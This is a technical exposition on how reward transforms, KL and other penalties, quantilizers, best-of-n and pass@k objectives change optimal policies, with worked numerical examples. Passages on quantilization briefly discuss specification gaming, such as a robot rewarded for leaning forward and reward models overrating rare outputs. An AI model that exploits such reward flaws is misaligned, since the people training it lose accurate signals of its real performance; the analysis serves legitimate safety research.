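In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern arrived at the same class of transforms by studying choices between lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, so a policy is a lottery over outputs. They showed that a person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function if the person can compare any two lotteries, has transitive preferences, treats no outcome as infinitely better than another, and keeps the same preference between two lotteries when each is mixed with the same third lottery. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) restates the result that positive affine transforms of that function are the only ones that preserve all the preferences.

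Choices between lotteries reveal the ratios of the utility gaps between outcomes as well as the ranking. A person might choose between the middle of three outcomes for certain and a gamble that gives the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. The value of p at which the person is indifferent is the middle outcome's utility on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 rank the outcomes in the same order as utilities of 0, 1 and 4, but the indifference value is 1/2 for the first set and 1/4 for the second.

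The theorem applies to the reward term of the KL-regularized objective but not to the whole objective. Under expected utility, a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either one. With the KL term, a mixture of two different policies that score equally well scores strictly higher than both, because the mixture's divergence is smaller than the average of their divergences. Preferences over lotteries do not determine the factor a, but the KL-regularized objective with a fixed β does, because a sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify one more unit of divergence.

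The randomness in a lottery can come from the environment rather than the policy. Suppose an agent can take a safe route with a reward of 1 or a risky route that yields 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The risky route is worth 0.8 on average, so the safe one is better. After squaring the rewards, the risky route is worth 1.6 and the safe one is still worth 1, so the risky route is better. Squaring changes the decision even though it preserves the order of the outcomes, the best policy is deterministic both times, and there is no regularization. Skalse and colleagues conclude that purely ordinal information is insufficient in stochastic environments. This problem affects an agent whose results depend on a website or another person's reply, but not a model that writes one answer and receives a score for it.

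### Problems with several steps

When an agent earns rewards over several steps, a transform that preserves the order of step rewards can still change which path has the higher total, even without randomness. For example, a path with step rewards of 1 and 1 has a total of 2, while a path with 0 and 1.9 has a total of 1.9. Squaring each step's reward makes the second path better, because the totals become 2 and 3.61. Squaring each path's total instead preserves the order of the paths. Anyone who transforms rewards in a sequential problem therefore needs to specify whether the transform applies to each step or to the total.

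Sequential problems also allow harmless reward changes that have no counterpart in the one-step case. Potential shaping, which Skalse and colleagues trace to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero for terminal states. It adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Over an episode, the discounted potentials cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so their ordering doesn't change.

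Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with entropy regularization and a fixed β there are no other harmless changes. Their result covers problems with a finite number of steps and extends earlier proofs for finite state and action spaces to continuous ones. Two rewards have the same optimal policy exactly when their difference at each step t has the form

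ψₜ(s) − E[ψₜ₊₁(s′) | s, a],

where a here denotes the agent's action, the expectation is over the next state s′, and ψ is zero after the last step. This is potential shaping with Φ = −ψ and no discounting. With a single step, the second term disappears and leaves ψ₁(s), an offset that depends only on the starting state. If that state is the prompt, this is b(x).

The theorem concerns an entropy bonus, but it extends to a KL penalty toward a reference policy if the reference's log-probabilities are bounded, because β·log π_ref can then be treated as part of the reward. This term is the same in both rewards, so it cancels from their difference.

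Text generation fits this description if each token is an action and the text so far is the state. Shaping can then add a bonus for a promising opening, but later shaping terms must cancel it by the time the text is complete. The total reward of the finished text changes only by ψ₁ of the prompt. The test for whether a reward change is harmless is therefore the same whether the whole answer is one step or each token is a step.

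Without regularization, many more reward changes are harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that a change preserves the set of optimal policies as long as the same actions remain best in every state, however much it distorts the margins between actions. The regularized policy's probabilities depend on those margins, so most of these changes alter that policy.

Skalse and colleagues also allow the reward to depend on the next state. An engineer can then move reward from one possible next state to another without changing the optimum, as long as each action's expected reward stays the same. That expected reward depends on the probabilities of the next states, so two rewards that were equivalent during training can lead to entirely different optimal behavior in an environment with different probabilities.

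### Comparing policies at equal KL

The invariance results suggest a test for whether a transform amounts to a change of β. If it does, some value of β makes its optimal policy identical to the original one. An engineer can therefore retune β until both policies have the same KL divergence from the reference and then compare their average raw rewards, rather than comparing the policies at the same β.

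In the three-output example, the optimal policy for the raw rewards at β = 1 has a KL divergence of about 0.297. The optimal policy has the same divergence at a β of about 2.10 if the rewards are squared, and about 0.72 if their square roots are used.

| Rewards optimized | β | First output | Second output | Third output | Mean raw reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.00 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.064 |
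| Squared | 2.10 | 0.342 | 0.275 | 0.382 | 1.040 |
| Square roots | 0.72 | 0.239 | 0.478 | 0.283 | 1.044 |

The policy for the squared rewards scores 0.43 below the optimum of the original objective at equal β, but only 0.024 below at equal KL. Most of the loss came from regularization that had become too weak, which retuning β corrects. The rest comes from the change of objective. Its effect on the average reward is small, but the policies clearly differ, since the raw rewards raise the second output's probability from its reference value of 0.300 and the squared rewards lower it.

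No other β makes the optimal policy for the squared rewards match the one for the raw rewards. The raw rewards add 1 to the log-odds of the second output against the first and 1 to the log-odds of the third against the second. At β = 2.10, the squared rewards add 0.48 and 1.43. Changing β scales both additions equally, so their ratio stays 1:3 and never becomes the 1:1 of the raw rewards.

When the transformed policy and the raw optimum have equal KL from the reference policy, the penalties cancel, so the transformed policy's shortfall in the objective is the difference in mean raw reward. This difference also equals β times the KL divergence of the transformed policy from the raw optimum, so dividing it by β gives that divergence, and a difference of zero proves that the two policies are the same. The comparison has to use raw reward, on which no transform can beat the raw optimum at the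 same KL. A transformed policy may well do better on some other measure, such as fresh human ratings, but that is evidence about which objective is preferable.

The engineer can run the test without training a model by reweighting reference samples, as described earlier. This gives the mean raw reward and the KL divergence for each transform over a range of β. After averaging both over prompts, the engineer finds the β at which each transform reaches the target divergence and compares the mean raw rewards there. This is a one-dimensional search, because the divergence falls steadily as β rises. Kallus shows that using m held-out prompts to choose β adds a policy error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m.

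*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reweights 8,192 outputs per prompt. It treats each prompt's pool as the entire reference distribution, which makes the rewards and divergences exact for that pool. However, a policy restricted to 8,192 equally likely outputs cannot have a divergence above log 8,192, about 9.0. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the full curve of reward against KL for a summarization task and a safety task. The reward estimates typically settled with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, though small values of β needed more.

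Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that when a policy optimizes one reward, its gain in any other reward equals the covariance, under the reference, between that other reward and the policy's normalized weights. For a large β, those weights are nearly linear in f(r), so the gain in raw reward is about cov(r, f(r))/β, and the KL divergence is about var(f(r))/(2β²). Eliminating β gives a quicker check: at a small fixed divergence, the transformed policy achieves a fraction of the best possible gain equal to the correlation between r and f(r).

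In the example, this correlation is 0.94 for squares and 0.98 for square roots. At a divergence of 0.297, which is no longer very small, both policies achieve about 0.96 of the best gain. With many prompts, the covariance and variances should be averages of the within-prompt values, to remove offsets that depend only on the prompt.

Kallus gives a bound that does not assume a small divergence. At a fixed shared budget, the policy changes by at most a constant times the error left after fitting one reward to the other with a single positive slope and a separate intercept for each prompt. The proof assumes that every output the reference can produce has at least some minimum probability. For long texts that minimum is extremely small, so the constant may be too large for the bound to be useful.

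A curved transform can become almost equivalent to a change of β, as smooth transforms of the quantile reward do when β approaches zero. Matrenok and colleagues show that, after β is rescaled, the divergence between the optimal policies shrinks at least in proportion to β. A transform that noticeably changes the objective at a moderate KL may therefore do little more than change the regularization strength when β is very small.

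Two policies can have the same average KL but different KL on individual prompts, so it helps to check each prompt as well as the average. On prompts A and B, the raw and squared rewards gave the same average divergence under the shared budget but divided it differently between the prompts.

Unlike a computed optimum, a trained model can fall below the curve without having optimized a transformed reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of the best achievable reward at every divergence they tested, even after an extensive search over settings. These runs optimized the same reward that the researchers used to judge them. A fairer comparison is between two models trained with the same algorithm and the same amount of tuning.

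Two trained models rarely end at the same divergence from the reference, but Kallus describes a way to adjust a model's divergence without retraining it. At each token, the sampler adds the reference's scores for the possible next tokens, weighted by 1 − 1/β, to the trained model's scores, weighted by 1/β. Setting β = 1 reproduces the trained model, and larger values move the result back toward the reference. This only approximates the correct tilt over complete texts, because it ignores how each token affects the total weight of the possible continuations. The approximation is good when the trained model stays close to the reference.

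The shape of the optimized reward can also be seen in the policy. For an exact optimum, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals the optimized reward divided by β, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Plotting this log-ratio against the raw reward for many outputs of one prompt gives a straight line if the transform only changed the regularization strength, and a curve in the shape of f if it changed the objective. For the change to be one of strength alone, the lines for different prompts must also have the same slope. For a trained model, the points will scatter, and a bend may also come from incomplete training.

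## Recognizing methods that need only the ranking

Some rules produce a random policy that stays exactly the same under every increasing transform. Randomness is therefore not what makes reward gaps matter, even though most of the policies that changed under a transform in these examples choose at random. There is a simple test for recognizing such rules.

### A test for rules that use only order

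Sort the reward levels of one prompt's outputs as r₁ < r₂ < … < r_K, and let Tₖ be the probability that a policy returns an output with reward rₖ or higher. For any transform f,

E[f(r)] = f(r₁) + Σ (f(rₖ) − f(rₖ₋₁))·Tₖ,

where the sum runs from k = 2 to K. The formula holds because an output at level j counts toward T₂ through Tⱼ. It therefore contributes f(r₁) plus every gap up to its own level, and these add up to f(rⱼ).

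An increasing transform can change the sizes of the gaps in this sum but not their signs. If one allowed policy has the highest possible Tₖ at every level, it has the highest average under every increasing transform, so the order of the rewards is enough to find it. If no allowed policy does, the optimal policy depends on the gaps. For any policy that is optimal under one set of gaps, some other policy has a higher Tₖ at some level, and a transform that makes the gap at that level large and all the others small gives that other policy the higher average.

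### Caps and floors

Suppose an engineer requires the probability of each output y to lie between a floor ℓ(y) and a cap u(y), and sets both bounds without using reward sizes. The best policy first gives every output its floor. It then gives the remaining probability to the highest-ranked output until that output reaches its cap, then to the next highest, and so on until no probability is left.

To prove this, let Tₖ be the total probability of all outputs at level k or above. Tₖ cannot exceed the sum of those outputs' caps, or 1 minus the sum of the floors of the outputs below them. Filling from the top always reaches one of these limits, because either every output in the group is at its cap or the probability runs out before any lower output gets more than its floor. Tₖ is therefore as high as possible at every level.

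In the earlier example with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, a floor of 0.1 and a cap of 0.6 on each output's probability give the policy (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), in order of increasing reward. Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 give the same policy. To keep trying new actions, an agent using standard epsilon-greedy exploration picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the best-rated one. This is the case with a floor of ε/N on the probability of each of N actions and no caps.

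### Quantilizers

The cap can also be proportional to the reference, so that π(y) ≤ π_ref(y)/q for some q between 0 and 1, with no floors. Filling from the top then multiplies the reference probability of the best outputs by 1/q until the total reaches 1. The result is the top fraction q of the reference distribution, rescaled to sum to 1. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this rule under the name quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer when the reference reflects what a human would do.

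When outputs are discrete, the boundary of the top fraction usually falls within the probability of a single output. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact definition: outputs above the boundary get π_ref(y)/q, the output on the boundary gets the remaining probability, and the rest get zero. At q = 0.25, the third output in the example gets 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 and the second gets the remaining 0.6, although its cap would allow more.

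Taylor's reason for capping the ratio was that the reward might leave out a cost. If c(y) is any hidden cost that is never negative, then the cap gives

Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q)·Σ π_ref(y)·c(y).

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the reference's, whatever the cost function is. The LessWrong forum post *when to use quantilization* explains that Taylor also proved that no other policy under the same cap has a higher expected reward. The caps-and-floors argument extends this to every increasing transform of the reward.

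The ranking is enough only once q is fixed. Choosing q by weighing reward against hidden cost depends on the reward sizes. A smaller q raises the average reward, but it also raises the largest possible hidden cost, which is k/q if the reference has an average hidden cost of k. Suppose an engineer chooses q to maximize the average reward minus k/q, with k = 0.2. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best choice is q = 0.4, which gives the policy (0, 0.75, 0.25). For rewards of 0, 1 and 4, which have the same ranking, the best choice is q = 0.1, and the policy always returns the third output.

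MIRI's description sorts actions by expected utility. A monotone transform of the expected utilities keeps that order. But when an action has uncertain results, transforming the utility of each result before averaging can change the order, as squaring did for the safe and risky routes.

The guarantee also depends on what the reward leaves out. Carey proves that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the missing part of the reward has an upper limit but can be arbitrarily bad. If the missing part can also be arbitrarily good, only copying the reference has any guarantee. Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks that gave the agent a flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, while its true score measured how long it kept going and how far it traveled. The quantilizers beat a fully optimizing agent on the true score in all three tasks. Compared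 with plain imitation of human demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer was much better at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The experiments trained networks to approximate each quantilizer, so approximation errors may explain part of the shortfall.

A method that combines a probability floor with a ratio cap also needs only the ranking. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) analyzes a case in which each output's probability must be at least 1 − ε times its reference probability and at most a fixed multiple of it. The optimal policy follows the reference with probability 1 − ε and a quantilizer with probability ε. With ε = 0.5 and a quantilizer that uses the top fifth of the reference, the example's policy is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3).

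### Total-variation budgets and penalties

The total-variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the amount of probability that must move to turn one policy into the other, and also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs.

With a budget of δ on this distance, the best policy moves δ of probability from the bottom of the ranking to the best output. This is optimal because the budget limits each Tₖ to its reference value plus δ, or to 1 if that is smaller, and the move reaches this limit at every level. For example, a budget of 0.2 turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

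Researchers in robust optimization know this result as a worst case, in which an adversary moves probability toward the largest loss. *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (2013) works through examples, including some with tied outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the highest average reward is δ times the highest reward plus (1 − δ) times the average reward in the top 1 − δ of the reference. In the example, this gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.9, the average reward of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) uses the same formula to plan for bad outcomes in control problems.

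For language models, this budget has a drawback that the KL divergence lacks. The formula uses the highest reward over all possible outputs, including those the reference never produces. With a learned reward, the whole budget could go to one string whose reward is high only because of an error in the reward model.

The reward gaps matter again if total variation (TV) is penalized instead of limited. Suppose the objective is E[r] − λ·TV, with a positive coefficient λ. Moving a unit of probability from output y to the best output raises the expected reward by the gap between their rewards and increases the penalty by λ. The optimal policy therefore moves all of y's probability if that gap exceeds λ and none of it if the gap is smaller. At λ = 1.5 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, only the first output's gap exceeds λ, so the policy is (0, 0.3, 0.7). With the square roots of the rewards, both gaps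 are below 1.5 and the policy stays at the reference. With the squares, both gaps are above 1.5 and the policy always returns the third output.

### Why a KL budget is different

The gaps between rewards still affect the optimal policy when the penalty is replaced with a budget on the KL divergence. They also affect it under an entropy floor, which requires the policy to have at least a given entropy. The next table shows the optimal policies for the raw and squared rewards.

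| Rule | Rewards 0, 1, 2 | Rewards 0, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total-variation budget of 0.2 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 |
| Total-variation penalty, λ = 1.5 | 0, 0.300, 0.700 | 0, 0, 1 |
| KL budget of 0.297 | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | 0.342, 0.275, 0.382 |
| Entropy floor of 0.832 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.124, 0.190, 0.686 |

Under the KL budget, the policy for the squared rewards returns the best output more often (0.382 against 0.343), but the policy for the raw rewards returns one of the best two outputs more often (0.72 against 0.66). No policy within the budget achieves both 0.382 and 0.72. Each increase in the best output's probability uses more of the budget than the last, leaving less for moving probability from the first output to the second. The sizes of the reward gaps determine which use of the budget is worth more.

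Linear limits can create the same conflict. Suppose outputs B, A and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 1.9 and lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words, and the average length may not exceed 200 words. Always returning A meets the limit, and so does an even mix of B and C. A has the higher average reward (1 versus 0.95), but if the rewards are squared, the mix does (1.805 versus 1). Optimizing under a limit on average length, cost or risk therefore requires reward gaps, even if the policy has no KL or entropy term.

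### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs independently from the reference, scores them and returns the one with the highest score, without solving an explicit optimization problem. It only compares the scores, so any strictly increasing transform leaves its result unchanged. The transform can differ between prompts, so the unknown offset b(x) in a learned reward does not affect which output is returned.

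Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution of the returned output, assuming that no two outputs have the same reward:

1. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the reference has a reward no higher than that of y, and F⁻(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower.
2. The best of n draws has a reward no higher than r(y) only if all n draws do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ.
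3. Its reward is strictly lower than r(y) with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ, by the same reasoning.
4. The probability that best-of-n returns y is the difference, F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

For the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the values of F are 0.6, 0.9 and 1. With n = 4, their fourth powers are 0.1296, 0.6561 and 1, so the best-of-4 policy is (0.130, 0.527, 0.344). The calculation doesn't use reward sizes. If several outputs tie and the engineer breaks ties at random, the formula gives the tied group's total probability, and each output's share of it is proportional to its reference probability.

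When rewards vary continuously, ties have probability zero and F(y) is the quantile reward of y, written u(y) below. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that best-of-n then multiplies the reference density of y by n·u(y)ⁿ⁻¹. The factor n appears because any of the n draws can win, and u(y)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 draws all score lower than y.

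This factor is never larger than n, and the same limit holds for individual outputs. Best-of-n therefore satisfies the same ratio cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and its average hidden cost is at most n times that of the reference. That quantilizer has at least as high an average reward under every increasing transform, but its KL divergence from the reference is larger. In the example, the divergence is 0.97 for the 0.25-quantilizer and 0.52 for best-of-4.

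### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For continuous rewards, the divergence follows from the density. It is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under best-of-n, or log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. The average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers treated as always exact, is only an upper bound when there are finitely many outputs and no ties. At n = 4 the formula gives 0.64, compared with 0.52 in the example. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extends the bound to rewards with ties and shows that it is exact if each output has a different reward and the reward's cumulative distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing.

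Without ties, the bound is close when the n draws are unlikely to include the same output twice. If no output has a reference probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The bound is poor when n is large enough that the best output usually appears among the draws. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a fair coin whose sides have rewards of 0 and 1. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

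Ties in reward can make the formula just as inaccurate for long texts, even though each individual text is rare. If a checker marks half of the reference's answers as correct, best-of-n can at most double the probability of each correct answer, so its divergence also stays below 0.69. Plotting reward against the formula's value would then overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the reference and make it look less efficient than it is.

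For rewards without ties, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on ε, the reference probability of the output that best-of-n returned:

(1 − ε)ⁿ·[log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]·log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε).

Averaging this over many runs gives the estimate, which never exceeds the simple formula and was close to the true divergence in numerical tests. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the estimate's average is an upper bound on the divergence.

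### Best-of-n as a tilted policy

The density of best-of-n has the same form as a tilted policy. For continuous rewards,

n·u(y)ⁿ⁻¹ = n·exp((n − 1)·log u(y)).

A tilted policy multiplies the reference by exp(r/β)/Z. Setting β = 1, r = (n − 1)·log u and Z = 1/n gives n·u^(n − 1), the factor for best-of-n. Best-of-n is therefore the optimal policy for the KL-regularized objective with reward (n − 1)·log u and β = 1, where u is the quantile reward. Equivalently, it is optimal for the reward log u at β = 1/(n − 1), so best-of-11 corresponds to β = 0.1.

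Best-of-n thus has its own reward gaps. They come from the reference distribution, so changing the reference changes them even if the reward model stays the same. The logarithm makes the gaps very uneven. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises log u by 0.69, but moving from the 98th to the 99th raises it by only 0.01. Best-of-n therefore strongly avoids outputs that rank low under the reference, but only weakly favors the best outputs over other very good ones unless n is large.

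With discrete outputs, best-of-n is still a tilted policy, but the reward it optimizes is the log of [F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ]/π_ref(y). In the three-output example at n = 4, the two gaps in this reward are 2.09 and 0.67. The two gaps in the raw reward are equal, so no β makes the raw-reward optimum match best-of-4.

### When best-of-n matches the raw-reward optimum

For continuous rewards, the two policies are the same if n·F(r)ⁿ⁻¹ equals exp(r/β)/Z at every reward r. Solving for F gives the exact condition that Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove:

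F(r) = exp((r − b)/(β(n − 1))) for r ≤ b,

where b is the highest reward. In words, the shortfall b − r must follow an exponential distribution with mean β(n − 1). Most reference outputs then score close to the maximum, and lower scores become steadily rarer. If the mean shortfall is s, the match holds for every n, with β = s/(n − 1).

Other reward distributions give a mismatch, though it can be small. Mroueh proves that if rewards under the reference are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average reward by more than σ·√(2·KL). The raw-reward optimum reaches this limit. With σ = 1, best-of-4 raises the average by 1.03, while the optimum at the same KL divergence raises it by 1.13. For best-of-1000, the gains are 3.24 and 3.44. Best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, therefore achieves more than 90 percent of the possible gain in both cases.

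Yang and colleagues compared the policies numerically on randomly generated references and rewards. For n up to 1,000, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the raw-reward optimum never exceeded 0.01 with more than 1,000 possible outputs, and stayed below 0.5 with fewer than 10. Part of this agreement may come from how they generated the rewards. They used logarithms of random probabilities, and the logarithm of a uniform random number has exactly the distribution that the matching condition requires.

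Best-of-n and the KL-budgeted optimum also approach each other for long outputs under certain assumptions. Yang and colleagues consider texts of m tokens in which the reference draws each token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. If n = exp(mδ) and the KL budget is mδ, the divergence of best-of-n from the budgeted optimum, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to references in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum of local scores.

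These results have little bearing on best-of-n at ordinary settings. They cover only the divergence per token, so the total divergence between the two policies can still grow with length. They also require n to grow exponentially with length, so at δ = 0.1 and 500 tokens, n would be exp(50), about 5 × 10²¹. Finally, they assume that the reward is a sum of local scores, which excludes many rewards, such as whether a final answer is correct.

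### Adding rewards before ranking

The scale of a single reward doesn't affect which output best-of-n picks, but when an engineer adds several rewards together first, their relative scales can. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A second, spurious score gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Weighting acceptability by 0.6 and the spurious score by 0.4 produces total rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable output ranks first.

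Halving the spurious score preserves its order but changes the totals to 0.58, 0.42 and 0.44, so the most acceptable output now ranks first. The reference in the example returns the third output only 2 percent of the time, but best-of-100 would return it 87 percent of the time with the original scores and almost never after the halving. Any increasing transform of the total is harmless, but transforming one of the scores before adding them can change which output ranks first.

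The same issue arises in more cautious versions of best-of-n. Plain best-of-n can select outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, so *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) ranks outputs by the reward model's score minus λ times an uncertainty penalty. Doubling the scores without changing λ has the same effect on the ranking as halving λ. A curved transform of the scores changes how much uncertainty the method accepts at different reward levels.

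An engineer can combine two scores without comparing their scales by discarding outputs below a threshold on one score and ranking the rest by the other. This method uses only the order within each score, as long as any transform applied to the first score is also applied to its threshold.

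## Finding the transform hidden in a training objective

Training on raw rewards can still optimize a transformed version of them. The penalty, the number of attempts that count toward success, and reward normalization during training can each act as a transform. One can find the transform by deriving the method's optimal policy π and applying the log-ratio check described earlier. Under the usual KL penalty, the equivalent reward is β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), up to an offset for each prompt.

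A hidden transform can act on each output's reward, which changes the relative sizes of the reward gaps between outputs for the same prompt. It can also act on a prompt's success probability, the total probability that the policy gives to correct outputs. This preserves these relative gaps but changes how much each prompt counts compared with the others.

### Penalties other than the usual KL divergence

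The KL divergence is not symmetric, so an engineer can also penalize KL(π_ref‖π), the average under the reference of log(π_ref/π). Researchers usually call this the forward KL and the standard penalty the reverse KL. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive its optimal policy:

1. Apart from terms that do not depend on π, the objective is Σ π(y)·r(y) + β·Σ π_ref(y)·log π(y).
2. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another must not help. The derivative r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) therefore has the same value at every output. Call that value Z_fwd.
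3. Solving for the policy gives π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(Z_fwd − r(y)).
4. The probabilities must be positive and sum to 1, which fixes Z_fwd at a value above the highest reward. It equals β plus the average reward under the optimal policy.

The equivalent reward under the reverse KL is −β·log(Z_fwd − r). Its slope, β/(Z_fwd − r), is positive and grows with r, so the forward KL acts as an increasing, upward-curving transform. Zhang and Ba also prove the converse, that the forward KL reproduces the tilted policy only if the engineer first applies a downward-curving transform to the reward.

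Other divergences have their own transforms. The Pearson χ² penalty is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference. When β is large enough to keep every probability positive, the optimum is π_ref·(1 + (r − m)/(2β)), where m is the reference's average reward. The equivalent reward is β·log(1 + (r − m)/(2β)), which is concave in r. The next table applies all three penalties to the example with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1.

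| Penalty | Optimal policy | Equivalent reward gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Forward KL | 0.272, 0.248, 0.480 | 0.60 and 1.76 |
| Pearson χ² | 0.450, 0.375, 0.175 | 0.51 and 0.34 |

The forward KL gaps have a ratio of 1 to 2.9, so swapping the two arguments of the divergence changes the objective about as much as squaring these rewards does. Unlike squaring, the forward KL is unaffected by offsets that depend only on the prompt. Adding 10 to every reward also adds 10 to Z_fwd, so the policy stays the same.

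The forward KL penalty does far less to suppress outputs that the reference almost never produces. Suppose the example has a fourth output with reward 3 and reference probability 10⁻²⁰. The tilted policy returns it with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹, while the forward KL optimum returns it 55 percent of the time. Training can reinforce such an output only after sampling it, so a run may never get near this optimum. Still, the forward KL penalty offers little protection if the reward model wrongly gives a rare output a very high score.

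This matters for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models. Its standard penalty is w − log w − 1, where w = π_ref/π for a sampled output. The penalty's average is the reverse KL, but the software differentiates each sampled term without accounting for the policy's effect on which outputs it samples, which gives the gradient of the forward KL. Implementations usually apply the penalty to each token separately. Zhang and Ba show that this ignores how a token affects the divergence of later ones, so the formula for complete outputs only approximates a run with per-token penalties.

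In their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search engine averaged 42.3 percent over seven test sets with a forward KL penalty and 36.4 percent with a reverse one. Adding a term that spreads probability over more tokens raised the reverse KL average to 42.5 percent. The forward and reverse KL runs used different learning rates, and the reference was a moving average of the policy itself, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hidden transform.

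### Success over several attempts

For tasks with a correctness checker, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent outputs is correct. If a single output is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For rewards with more than two levels, max@k is the expected highest reward among k outputs. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok and colleagues derive the policies that maximize these quantities under a reverse KL penalty. They aim to control sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily. This raises the success rate of a single attempt but often reduces the number of problems the model can solve in many attempts.

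The pass@k optimum follows from the slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k:

1. A small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase.
2. Let p* be the success probability of the optimal policy. Near that policy, the objective responds to small changes as if every correct output had a reward of k(1 − p*)^(k−1) and every wrong one had a reward of 0.
3. Pass@k is a concave function of the policy, so a policy that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

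The optimal policy is therefore proportional to

π_ref(y)·exp(k(1 − p*)^(k−1)·r(y)/β).

The multiplier depends on the optimal policy itself because an extra correct output is useful only when the other k − 1 attempts fail. Adding up the probabilities of the correct outputs gives an equation for p*, where p_ref is the reference's success probability:

log(p*/(1 − p*)) − log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) = k(1 − p*)^(k−1)/β.

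As p* rises, the left-hand side rises and the right-hand side falls or stays constant, so the equation has exactly one solution. The next table gives that solution for β = 0.5.

| Reference success rate | Optimum, k = 1 | Optimum, k = 4 | Reward multiplier, k = 4 | Effective β, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.244 | 1.73 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.451 | 0.395 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.967 | 0.809 | 0.03 | 18 |

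With k = 4, the policy barely changes on the easy prompt, where at least one of four attempts already succeeds almost always. Matrenok and colleagues describe this as shifting optimization pressure toward hard problems, but the shift is relative. At this β, pass@4 pushes the policy harder than ordinary training does only on prompts with a reference success rate below about 0.07, and at 0.1 it pushes slightly less.

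A correctness reward takes only two values, so on any single prompt the hidden transform is equivalent to changing β. The change differs between prompts, so no single β for ordinary training reproduces the pass@k policy.

Max@k also changes the gaps within a prompt. Let F(u) be the probability that an output of the optimal policy has a reward of at most u. The equivalent reward is

S(r) = k·∫ F(u)^(k−1) du,

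with the integral running up to r. Its slope, k·F(r)^(k−1), is k times the probability that the other k − 1 outputs score no higher than r. This slope grows with r, so the transform curves upward. In the three-output example with k = 4 and β = 1, the two raw gaps of 1 become 0.28 and 1.26, and the optimal policy is about (0.410, 0.271, 0.319). Compared with the tilted policy, it returns the worst output much more often (0.410 against 0.279), because a bad output does little harm when the best of four counts.

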